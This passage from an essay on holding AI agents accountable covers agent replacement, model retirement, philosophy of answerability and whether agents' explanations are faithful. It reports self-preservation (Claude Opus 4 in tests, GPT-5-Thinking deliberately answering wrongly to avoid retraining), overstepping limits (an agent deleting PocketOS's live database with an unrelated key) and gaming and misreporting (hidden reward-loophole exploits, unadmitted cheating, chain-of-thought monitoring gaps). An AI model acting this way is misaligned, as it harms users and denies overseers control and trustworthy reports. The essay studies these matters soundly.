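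Arbel and colleagues argue that the effect of shutting down an AI depends on whether its copies share the same goals. If they do, ending one conversation does little to those goals, because the other copies keep pursuing them. If each conversation has its own goals, set by the user's request, ending it matters more. Nobody has established which is true of present models, so a user who threatens to close her account may be threatening a different agent from the one that did what she objects to.

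Arbel and colleagues propose that AI systems should act through an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and its acts would carry a digital certificate. The AI systems in charge would have a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly organised A-corps would go broke. Courts could then take away resources that an A-corp needs. This might suit long-running agents with ambitious goals, but an agent whose only goal is a short task, such as booking a flight, would have little to lose.

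### Agents that return under new names

When voters remove a politician, everyone still knows who he is. Leibo and colleagues observe that human accountability relies on this "identity friction", since people cannot easily change their faces or their relationships. A sanctioned AI agent, however, might come back as a copy with new credentials. They compare this to a phoenix company, which closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name.

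If a removed agent can return at once, it loses almost nothing by being removed, so the threat of removal deters it little even if it wants to keep its role. Such returns also make it harder for users to select good agents. Suppose that users drop every agent that gets its first booking wrong, and that half of the supposedly new agents on the market are dropped ones with new names. Since 77% of the dropped agents are careless, the share of good agents among the newcomers falls from 70% to about 46%. The expected error rate of a newcomer picked at random rises from 15.5% to about 24%.

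Leibo and colleagues discuss several remedies. A registry could give each agent a permanent identifier and require a deposit, which the agent would forfeit for misconduct. It could also record which agent created which, and put newcomers from a sanctioned operator on probation. In another version, an agent could operate only if a supervisor or an organisation vouched for it, and that sponsor would lose standing if the agent did harm.

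Requiring every product to disclose which model it runs on and when that model last changed might be enough for the user with the $640 ticket. She could then connect a product's new name to its model's past record. Leibo and colleagues note that a small number of identifiable companies make the base models, which should make such a rule workable.

### Leaving and complaining

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two ways in which people respond when a company or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or complain in the hope of improving it, which he calls voice. Exit is quick and needs nobody's permission, but the company does not learn from it what went wrong. The customers who care most about quality, whose complaints would have been most useful, are often the first to leave.

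Hirschman noticed that exit can fail even in a competitive market. If two companies' agents both overlook refund terms, each company might lose 1,000 disappointed users a month to the other. Neither company's sales would fall, so neither would have much reason to fix the fault.

When exit does work, it puts pressure on a company. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguish seven kinds of accountability, including market accountability, in which investors and consumers constrain an organisation. Losing subscribers gives a developer a reason to train a better model, but it gives the agent that bought the ticket no reason to do better unless the agent cares about keeping users. Redwood Research speculates that some models might.

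Replacing an agent also takes time. If a wrong booking costs the user $200 on average, replacing her agent after that first error saves her about $33 per booking. If teaching a new agent her preferences takes $300 worth of her time, she has to make ten bookings before she comes out ahead. Someone who flies three times a year would do better to keep an agent that is probably careless. Kartik and colleagues cite work by the economist Roger Myerson on the extreme case, in which voters would lose so much by replacing politicians that they keep ones who never do any work.

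She could save much of the $300 if she could take the old agent's notes with her. Whether she can depends on the company, which has a commercial reason to make the transfer difficult. The notes may also carry an old fault to the new agent, such as the rule that Illingworth had forgotten.

A perfect copy of an agent's notes does not preserve the whole agent. Leibo and colleagues discuss a Reddit community, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, whose members have developed AI companions through long conversations. A companion's character depends on both the chat records and the particular model, and a newer model may respond quite differently to the same records. For some members, the withdrawal of a model feels like the death of someone they loved. A person who only wants refundable tickets will mind less, but a new model may also respond differently to her old instructions.

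### Who decides when a model goes

A client can dismiss his realtor without ending the realtor's career, so a user doesn't need to be able to shut down a model to have the same power over it. But a client can also keep a realtor he likes, while users often can't do this with a model because the developer decides how long to offer it. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's guide for its customers, defines a "retired" model as one that no longer answers requests, and Anthropic sets the retirement date.

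OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said that they needed more time and preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. GPT-5.1 followed less than a month later, on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. By voicing their objections, these users delayed GPT-4o's removal and gained some influence over later models.

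量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how some users were still campaigning in October to save GPT-4o, under the name Keep4o. Other companies' software could still use the model, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this too will end in January 2027. One campaigner has asked OpenAI to release the weights without the training data or methods, which he compares to sharing a finished dish and keeping the recipe. Users could then keep the model for as long as they liked, but nobody could withdraw it if it turned out to be harmful.

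Anthropic has taken some steps to help such users. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly because people who value a particular model lose out when it is retired. It also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It does not promise this for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. Developers rarely delete models altogether, as Caswell (2026) explains in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, so what users lose is mostly access.

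A government can also take a model away. Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026) reports that the Trump administration forced Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

Decisions like these weaken any deterrent effect of a user's threat to replace her agent. Suppose she would replace it after 40% of lapses and never otherwise. If the developer has a 60% chance of retiring the model that year regardless of how it behaves, the agent loses its role with probability 0.76 after a lapse and 0.60 without one. The lapse therefore adds 0.16 to the risk, compared with 0.40 if the developer were certain to keep the model. Governors in their last permitted term are an extreme case, since they will leave office whatever they do.

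### Agents that do not mind being replaced

Some evidence suggests that models mind being replaced. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, especially when its replacement would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but sometimes misbehaved when the scenario left it none. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, finds that older Claude models are often strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so. She does not entirely welcome the change because she suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the developer.

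These findings concern a developer retiring a model, so they don't show that any model minds when one user closes her account. If the trend Starlight describes continues, the threat of removal will have even less effect.

Many developers would welcome that. Soares and colleagues named the design aim of corrigibility in their 2015 paper "Corrigibility." A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist, since it can't pursue them after being switched off. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models requires them to accept shutdown, and the October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also puts its models under human oversight.

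Corrigibility can conflict with deterrence. One proposal that Soares and colleagues examined adjusts an agent's goals so that it expects to do equally well whether or not anyone shuts it down. In the deterrence condition, this sets V to zero for shutdown. The agent then has no reason to prevent its removal, but also no reason to behave well to avoid it. Soares and colleagues did not think the proposal solved the whole problem, but if a designer achieved its aim, nobody could deter the agent by threatening to shut it down.

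The conflict is only partial, because an agent could mind being removed without resisting it. Most politicians hate losing elections but still leave office when they lose. A developer might try to build an agent that places some value on its role and far more on respecting the user's decision. But the tests on Claude Opus 4 suggest that an aversion to replacement can be dangerous in a capable model. Creating that aversion so that users can threaten the agent with replacement seems unwise when a trial run and an approval step would prevent most wrong tickets without it.

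An agent that does not mind removal can still be a good choice for the role, and the user can still replace it if its record is bad. It might also accept removal because another agent would serve the user better. A lawyer who sees that a colleague would serve her client better may recommend the colleague and hand over the file, and nobody thinks her a worse representative for it. Similarly, an AI agent that cared about its user's trips could tell her that another agent handles refund terms more reliably, and leave clear notes for its successor. This is close to Mansbridge's ideal of a representative who wants what the constituent wants without having to be threatened.

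An agent can accept removal for a reason without accepting it from anyone who asks. Ash deleted its own memory for an impostor, but its real owner had not decided anything. The agent also has to treat the right person's decision as final, and designers usually give the developer more authority than the user. If the user wants to keep her agent and the developer wants to retire it, a corrigible agent will let the developer retire it.

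## What counts as giving reasons to a user

A user who decides to keep her AI agent can still ask it why it bought the $640 ticket. She might get any of four kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | What the agent might say about the ticket |
|---|---|
| A record of what it did | "I compared 38 fares on Tuesday and paid $640 for a non-refundable one." |
| A causal explanation | "Your refund rule had dropped out of my input, so I picked the cheapest fare." |
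| A justification | "A refundable ticket cost $910, and you had said you were sure to travel." |
| An acknowledgement of fault | "You asked for a refundable ticket and I bought the wrong one. That was my mistake." |

An agent can give any one of these without the others. The software's log provides a record even if nobody can explain the choice. An engineer who finds that the refund rule dropped out has explained the purchase without justifying it. The point about the $910 fare might be a good one even if it did not influence the agent. An agent can apologise without knowing what it did, or for a ticket it never bought.

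Philosophers usually reserve the word "answer" for some ways of explaining conduct. According to Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024), someone who answers for her conduct says what good she saw in it. It isn't enough to point to the causes of her behaviour or to give a detached report, as an eyewitness would. But sometimes an acknowledgement is enough. Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The parents can demand an answer from him, and it may be enough for him to say that he did his best, that he failed, and that the failure was beyond his control.

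A correct causal explanation can also miss the point of the question. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, imagines asking a friend why he always chews with his mouth open. "Because I need to breathe while eating" is accurate but rather rude, while "Sorry, I have a cold" is what the questioner wanted to hear. For the user with the $640 ticket, the causal explanation is the most useful if she wants to prevent another wrong booking, but she needs the justification if she wants to decide whether the agent acted well on her behalf.

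### What makes an answer an account

Waldron expects an agent to give his account on demand, to supply it himself and to make it understandable. An AI agent could be better than a realtor at answering on demand, because it will answer at any hour and as often as the user asks. But it can do so only while a record exists. If the product deletes its records after 30 days, a user who discovers the refund terms when she cancels two months later will get either no account or an invented one.

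Waldron regards a client's difficulty in understanding a lease or a tax change as a problem for the professional to solve, and asks for honesty as well as clarity. AI agents are good at rewording things, but they may leave out what matters. For example, "I found you the best fare" is easy to understand but leaves out the refund terms.

He also says that an accountable person must justify his conduct to someone who will assess it. So his account contains at least a record and a justification. He does not ask separately for a causal explanation, perhaps because a client usually assumes that her realtor acted on the reasons he gives. A user cannot yet assume this about an AI agent.

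Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which one side explains itself to the other, from deliberative accountability, in which both sides ask and answer questions. An agent that emails its user a list of its purchases every Friday, with the reason for each, gives a narrative account.

In a deliberative account of the $640 ticket, the user might begin by asking why the agent passed over the $910 one. Suppose the $910 ticket is fully refundable. If c is the chance that she cancels, it costs her 910 × (1 − c) on average, while the other ticket costs $640 whether or not she cancels. The refundable ticket is therefore cheaper on average only if c is above about 30%. The agent gives her this reason and asks how likely she is to cancel. She says 40%, because her mother is ill. The refundable ticket then costs $546 on average, so the agent's reason fails. She may also reply that she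 gave the agent a rule so that it would not make this calculation for her. With only a Friday email, the agent would not have learned about her mother, and the user would not have learned that her rule can add $270 to the price of a trip.

### Whose judgment the action reflects

It makes sense to scold a dog that has chewed up a couch, but not to ask it to justify itself. In *Deep Responsibility*, the philosopher Angela Smith says a person is responsible for something, in the sense of being answerable for it, if they are connected to it in such a way that one could intelligibly ask for their reasons.

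A person can be answerable for something she did not choose if it reflects her judgment about reasons. Smith's example in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) is forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but what we remember depends partly on what we think is important, so the friend can fairly ask for an explanation.

Hubbs describes T. M. Scanlon's version of this approach as perhaps the best known. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon calls an attitude judgment-sensitive if a fully rational person would have it when she judged there was enough reason for it, and lose it when she judged there was not. Fear is judgment-sensitive, but hunger is not. Smith notes that Scanlon's 2008 book seems to move away from this position and no longer ties moral appraisal to a demand for justification. The idea that blame adjusts a relationship comes from that later book.

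An AI agent's "forgetting" may be quite unlike Smith's. If a long conversation pushed the refund rule out of the model's input, the purchase doesn't reflect a judgment that refunds are unimportant. If the model still had the rule and chose the cheap fare anyway, the purchase may reflect how much weight it gives to price. Only in that case would Smith's demand for reasons apply to something in the agent.

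David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, distinguishes three kinds of responsibility where Smith sees one. As Tigard reports his view, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability concerns her judgment, and accountability concerns her regard for other people. This use of "accountability" is narrower than the one in political theory. Someone is answerable for an action if she could in principle give her reasons for doing it instead of something else. For the AI agent, the relevant reasons would be its reasons for buying the $640 ticket instead of the $910 one.

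The dispute affects how much a user must assume about an AI agent when she asks for its reasons. Smith thinks that all responsibility is answerability, and that anyone answerable for breaking a moral norm is blameworthy. If an agent were answerable in Smith's sense, it would also be open to blame. On Shoemaker's view, a user could ask for the agent's reasons and assess them without deciding whether it has any regard for her. Shoemaker's view suits the evidence better, because it is easier to test how an agent weighs prices than whether it respects anyone.

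*Answerability without reasons* rejects an assumption that Smith, Scanlon and Shoemaker share. It argues that holding people answerable for intentional actions is mainly about practical standards, and that people are open to criticism because they have complex capacities for carrying things out. An AI agent that books 3 June instead of 3 July has no reason for doing so, but its user can still criticise how it did the job. AI agents would more easily count as answerable on this view, since they plainly carry out complex tasks. But this kind of answerability would give the user less, because an agent can admit that it fell short of a standard without being able to say why.

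### Three things an agent needs

The agent's justification for the $640 purchase must cite reasons that guided its choice, or it has nothing to do with the purchase. A researcher could test for such reasons by having the agent choose between the two fares 100 times. In 50 trials the user has said she is certain to travel, and in the other 50 that she may have to cancel. If the agent buys the non-refundable ticket 45 times in the first set and 10 times in the second, the risk of cancellation guides its choices. If it buys that ticket 45 times in both, it cannot truthfully cite her certainty as its reason.

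The agent also needs access to those reasons when the user asks. Otherwise it can only make up a plausible explanation, as a stranger could after looking at the receipt.

The agent must also be able to revise its reasons when someone shows that they are bad. According to Kiener, Shoemaker treats an action as reflecting someone's judgment if she still endorses her reason afterwards, or if it makes sense for her to look back and change how she decides. If an agent tells the user she is right about her mother but books the next trip exactly as before, it has not revised its reasons.

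Requiring access to one's own reasons may seem too strict. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, point to evidence from cognitive science that people often do not know why they acted and make up reasons when asked. We still expect them to answer. Someone who hits another person without thinking has no reason to give, but will recognise that the victim may demand one.

Vallor and Vierkant draw on philosophers, including McGeer, who see responsible agency as a skill that people have to keep up. Vallor and Vierkant liken it to mountain biking, as opposed to lactose intolerance, which a person simply has. On this view, we ask people for reasons partly because being asked makes them better at acting on good ones. A person with poor access to her reasons can therefore still take part in giving them, as long as doing so improves her. Vallor and Vierkant think it highly unlikely that today's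 AI systems could maintain such a skill, because they think these systems understand neither moral norms nor the reasons behind people's reactions. So they would not excuse a machine's invented reasons because people invent them too.

### Véliz on sentience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that only a sentient being, one that can at least feel pleasure and pain, can be answerable to others. Her moral zombies act exactly like moral people but feel nothing. She argues that they cannot be moral agents because a moral agent acts for moral reasons, a consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to them, and nothing matters to a being that feels nothing.

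Suppose a robot offers to carry a struggling person's groceries. In Véliz's view, the person's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is only following an instruction. Or suppose someone asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to that reason, since it has never felt pain.

The foot case is persuasive where the reason is somebody's pain. The main reason against the $640 ticket was that the user would lose her money if she cancelled, and an agent could weigh that without knowing how a loss feels. Véliz limits the doubt about zombies to "some moral cases". Her argument might therefore allow an AI agent to answer for its choice of fares but not for a cruel email it sent to the user's sister. That would still be a serious limit, because people who act for others often have to decide how to treat third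 parties.

Véliz also says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This is true of software that scores loan applications. But an agent built on a language model might well switch to a refundable fare when the user mentions that her mother is ill, even though no instruction connects illness with fares.

Véliz anticipates the reply that acting like a moral agent is all there is to being one. One of Véliz's two main points against it is that software follows proxies for moral reasons, and the proxies sometimes fail. A program that avoids suffering by never making anyone cry would wrongly avoid vaccinating children. Developers of language models do not write such rules one by one, but training can also produce a proxy, as it did when the late version of o3 sided with its grader. An agent like that might give the user's interests as its reason when it was aiming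 for a high score.

She also raises the familiar worry that the people behind the software will escape blame. That is a good reason to keep those people answerable, but it does not rule out an agent also telling its user why it bought a ticket.

Someone can be sentient and still be unable to give reasons for a decision. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger after an automated system has cancelled and rebooked flights. She can feel the passenger's anger, but she has no insight into the decision and no power to change it. They call her "no more than an organic display screen". An AI agent with a record of its choice could tell its user more, even if it feels nothing.

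When an agent gives a user a reason, she still has to decide whether to believe it. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) argues that if machines cannot be held responsible, this affects when their outputs can count as reasons for belief. The user might then have to treat "I compared 38 fares" like a thermometer reading. She could rely on it if someone had checked that the agent's reports were accurate, but the agent's assurance that it was telling the truth would add nothing.

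### Answering as part of a human practice

Tigard asks less of machines, defining technological answerability as the capacity to recognise people's demands for answers and respond accordingly. He accepts that machines do not have reasons in the sense that people do, but thinks people can still have worthwhile exchanges with them. He worries that without such exchanges, people will lose their understanding of why things happen around them.

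He distinguishes answers from full technical explanations. Someone who asks a music app why it played a song doesn't want a description of its neural network. She might want to hear that she liked similar songs before, or that the record label paid for the recommendation.

The music example also shows a weakness in the proposal. If the label paid but the app says that she liked similar songs, the false answer may satisfy her as well as the true one, and perhaps better. Tigard intends the app to give the relevant causal information, but he also says that an answer need not state the precise reason for an action, because people sometimes ask only to express a concern or share an experience. Such answers do little harm among friends. But a user deciding whether to trust an agent with her next $640 needs the answer to be true, and she cannot judge that by whether it satisfies her. Tigard takes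 the risk of deception seriously and does not claim that developers should build answerability into every device.

Vallor and Vierkant belong to Making Systems Answer, a project that expects less of the machine. The University of Edinburgh's project description, *Making systems answer*, states that AI does not itself meet the conditions for being held accountable. The project aims to have organisations answer for their systems, with help from software. Vallor and Vierkant allow that the machine parts of a system might give limited answers of their own.

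The project's prototype shows how this division of labour works. Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues (2023), in *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems*, start from the real case of Kathryn, a hospital patient with endometriosis. The hospital stopped giving her opioid medication because an automated system had rated her at high risk of addiction. The system had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Their chatbot would take someone like Kathryn through three stages:

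- **Explanation:** the chatbot gives the reasons for the decision, and Kathryn can challenge them.
- **Action update:** if the information was wrong, the hospital can change the decision.
- **Remedy:** Kathryn can ask for compensation, or for a promise to change the system, and can accept or refuse what she is offered.

The chatbot matches each question to one of a set of prepared responses. When Kathryn says the prescriptions are not hers, it connects her to a member of staff, who checks and restarts the treatment. This would be a great improvement on what happened to her. But the chatbot did not calculate the score, takes its reasons from a store of information, and leaves any revision to people. It helps the hospital to answer but does not itself answer for anything. The user's AI agent is different because the software the user questions also bought the ticket.

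For *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability*, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023) held interviews and focus groups about health, finance and government. They tentatively found that people will accept answers from a system rather than a person when the stakes are low, if the answers are concise, open to follow-up questions, and either accurate or clear about how accurate they can be. In *Exploring Expert and Public Perceptions of Answerability and Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, Hatherall and Sethi (2025) add that people often need answers about what a system will do in future. If a booking agent says it will check the refund terms next time, its user has reason to believe this only if the agent saves the promise somewhere that affects its next booking.

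### Agents that demand accounts as well

Cranefield and Oren give software a larger role than the other proposals do. They want agents that can explain their actions, demand explanations from others, and use what they learn. For instance, a user's agent might ask an airline's booking agent why the refund terms changed after the sale. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda and a fictional example, but have not built such a system.

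Cranefield and Oren's agents would keep a trace of each task, recording the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, the one it took and why, and what happened next. If the flight-booking agent also stored the exact input the model received, its user could learn whether the refund rule had dropped out of the input or the model had failed to follow it. The whole trace would be too much for her to read, so Cranefield and Oren suggest that the agent choose a summary and refine it as she asks questions, which is close to what Waldron expects of a lawyer.

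They differ from Waldron about when to ask for an account. In their scheme, a poor result starts the process, and the person owed an account then considers whether asking for it is worth the trouble. A passenger whose taxi driver estimated 20 to 30 minutes has no complaint if the ride takes 25. This is sensible advice about when to use the right to an account, but a user who asks only after bad results will miss cases where an agent breaks her rules and gets lucky, as when the $640 ticket looks like a bargain because she doesn't cancel her trip.

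Cranefield and Oren also want agents to answer what-if questions. The user could ask whether the agent would have bought the refundable ticket if it had been told about her mother. She would have to take a realtor's word for the answer to such a question, but an AI agent's software could restore the original input, add the fact about her mother, and run the choice again several times without paying for a ticket.

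In a fictional example, robots deliver supplies after an earthquake. One arrives hours late because of a hazard that was not on its map, and the human operator asks why it didn't request a new survey. It replies that its rule allows a request only if the map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour.

This robot has everything an agent needs except, perhaps, the capacity to revise its reasons. The rule it cites is the rule that guided it, so its causal explanation and its justification are the same. But the operator corrects the robot by changing the rule, and nothing in the story requires the robot to see that the new rule is better. The operator also tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often, and a few days later several of them stop working. Drones that could question an order as well as explain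 their actions might have prevented this.

A language model does not choose a fare by looking up a single rule, so its trace cannot contain one, but it could contain a reason the model wrote down before paying. Recording the reason beforehand would at least stop the agent from inventing a better one after the user complained, but the model might write one reason and act on another.

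## Whether an agent's explanations report why it acted

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage their bookings. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why and published its answer the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate version of a system for testing changes, when its login details failed to match. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to send one deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab confirms the request and adds that the key gave access to everything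 in the account. Crane had created the key only to manage web addresses.

When Crane wrote his post, he believed he had lost three months of bookings, because the deletion appeared to have erased the recent backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes his 27 April message saying that Railway had recovered the data. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway confirmed the recovery by email.

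### What a log could confirm

Crane calls the agent's answer a confession. The answer mixes statements about what the agent did with statements about what it thought and wanted, and a reader can check only some of them against a log.

| What the agent wrote | What could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation |
| Its instructions forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested | The standing instructions |
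| It had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether staging shared its storage with other systems | The log of its searches and requests |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Nothing in the log |
| It was trying to fix the login problem | The log shows only that the deletion came after the problem |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing in the log |

Even the checkable statements need care. The rule the agent quoted concerns commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the deletion was not a git command. The agent argued that deleting storage was far worse than the examples in the rule. That is a sensible reading, but it is an interpretation. The confession also leaves out that the agent took a key from a file unrelated to its task, which the log would show.

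The log may show that the agent never checked the storage, but it can't show whether the agent guessed or never considered the question, because the log would be the same in both cases. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out how easily people can find a motive that fits whatever an agent does. If the agent crosses a boundary, they can write that finishing the task mattered more to it, and if it stops, they can write that it understood and respected the boundary.

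Crane and Abdelwahab both describe the deletion as an attempt to fix a problem, but the only evidence either offers for this motive is the agent's own words. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, a proposal for investigating losses that AI systems cause, would rate the evidence more highly if PocketOS had kept matching records of the prompt, the agent's plan, its requests and the credentials it used. Better records might still not show the motive. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted another firm's live database. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) reconstructs the user's prompt, the command and the deletion from public reports, but marks the model's deliberation as opaque.

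### How an agent produces its answer

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the software typically gives the model the standing instructions, the conversation, the requests the agent made and the replies it received, followed by the question. The model then writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, as it writes everything else. This is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one given after the action. It is faithful if it names the factors that produced the action.

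The model could have written every statement in the PocketOS confession by reading such a record. This includes the motives, since anyone who reads that an agent hit a login problem and then deleted something will suspect it was trying to fix the problem. A different model given the same record might have written much the same confession, even though it had nothing to do with the deletion.

The model may have slightly more information than the text provides. It processes its input in a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before, and as it writes it can draw on some of its results for earlier parts of the text. The LessWrong discussion *AI chatbots don't know why they did it* explains that this does not let the model replay a decision, because the original choice used every layer, while the model would have to reconstruct that choice in fewer layers to leave some for putting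 it into words. If the software has shortened the record or switched to another model in the meantime, some or all of the earlier results are lost.

An agent has no guaranteed access to the computation that produced its action. The computer scientist Sarkar (2024) concludes that a model's explanations are outputs like any other, with no special authority about the outputs they explain. They can still be correct, because a model can read its own log and work out why it acted, much as a detective can work out a motive without having been at the scene.

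An agent will explain its actions least accurately when the cause is missing from its log. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant whose user had told it only to suggest which emails to delete. The assistant lost this instruction when it compressed its input, and it deleted more than 200 emails. If its log contained no trace of the lost instruction, the assistant could not have named the real cause when its user asked. The same would be true of the $640 ticket if the refund rule had dropped out of the input.

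### People invent reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described the best-known human case in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers to pick the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when the researchers suggested it.

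Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases draw on common beliefs about what usually influences people, rather than looking inward. That is why outsiders who only hear the situation described often guess the same influences that the participants report. An agent explaining its own log is in much the same position as those outsiders, and it learned its beliefs about motives from human writing.

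The comparison fails in at least two respects. Nisbett and Wilson's examples are mostly quick judgments under influences that people hardly notice. Someone who spends a week deciding whether to sell her flat usually remembers what she considered, while an agent may have nothing from the time of its decision except text. But an invented reason is easier to expose in an agent than in a person, because software can restore the agent's input and let it choose again, whereas nobody can send a shopper in their study back to the table with no memory of having chosen.

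### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can tell whether an explanation is faithful when they planted the cause themselves. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, the hint had very probably caused the change. They then checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

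Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it, so the omissions were not just a result of brevity. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a model on tasks with a loophole that earned high scores for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions it acknowledged doing so in under 2% of cases.

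An agent that buys flights could do the same. Suppose the airline's page labels the $640 fare "recommended" and the agent chooses that fare because of the label. In its reasoning, the agent might discuss arrival times and baggage at length and never mention the label. The model wrote that reasoning before anyone complained, so there is little reason to expect it to disclose more when it explains the choice after a complaint.

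*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model gave an answer) from questions about process (what steps it took). A list of the 38 fares an agent compared describes its process, but the user's question about the ticket is about influence. Some newer tests of influence resemble her situation more closely than the exam-hint tests do. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes one in which stored information about a user can sway the advice she gets, and a second model has to detect this from the first model's written reasoning without seeing the final answer.

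Training can make such omissions more common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run in which training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of the model's exploits of scoring flaws that its reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of the exploits stayed roughly constant. A developer who rewards reasoning for looking good may therefore get reasoning that looks better but reveals less.

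### What models can detect about themselves

A model can also describe a method that it did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. That description is a good justification, because it shows why 95 is correct, but it is a false causal explanation.

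Other experiments suggest that models have some access to their internal states. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) identified the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it while a model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best-performing models, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

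Another of his experiments is closer to what a user wants to know. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply as though the model had written it, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. When he also inserted the pattern for "bread" into the model's internal activity before that point, it more often replied that the word was intended and offered a story to explain it.

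The text was the same both times, so the model's answer about whether it had meant the word evidently depended on something else, namely its internal state. Its explanation of why did not depend on that state and was made up. If agents in ordinary use are similar, asking one whether it meant to buy the $640 ticket might be somewhat more informative than asking why.

### Training models to confess

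The PocketOS agent confessed readily, but Crane already knew about the deletion. Models may be less forthcoming about things the user hasn't discovered. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

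*How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method OpenAI has tried, which rewards models for reporting honestly on their own answers. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions the answer should have satisfied, assess whether it satisfied each one, and note any uncertainties or difficult judgments. Training scores this report only for honesty, and an admission does not lower the score for the original answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault. OpenAI found that models that misbehaved were very likely to confess. Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases.

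In one example of such a confession, researchers gave OpenAI's model GPT-5-Thinking ten simple maths questions and told it they would wipe and retrain it if it got more than half of them right. In its chain of thought, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes from MIT Technology Review, the model planned to answer five questions wrongly so that it could stay deployable. It did so, and then confessed. Under the heading "Why", it wrote only that it had intentionally answered those questions incorrectly, leaving out the motive it had given in its chain of thought.

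This omission is understandable given the training, because a grader can check an admission against what the model did but has nothing to check most reported motives against. The method should therefore help a user find out that her agent ignored the refund rule, but it gives her little assurance about why.

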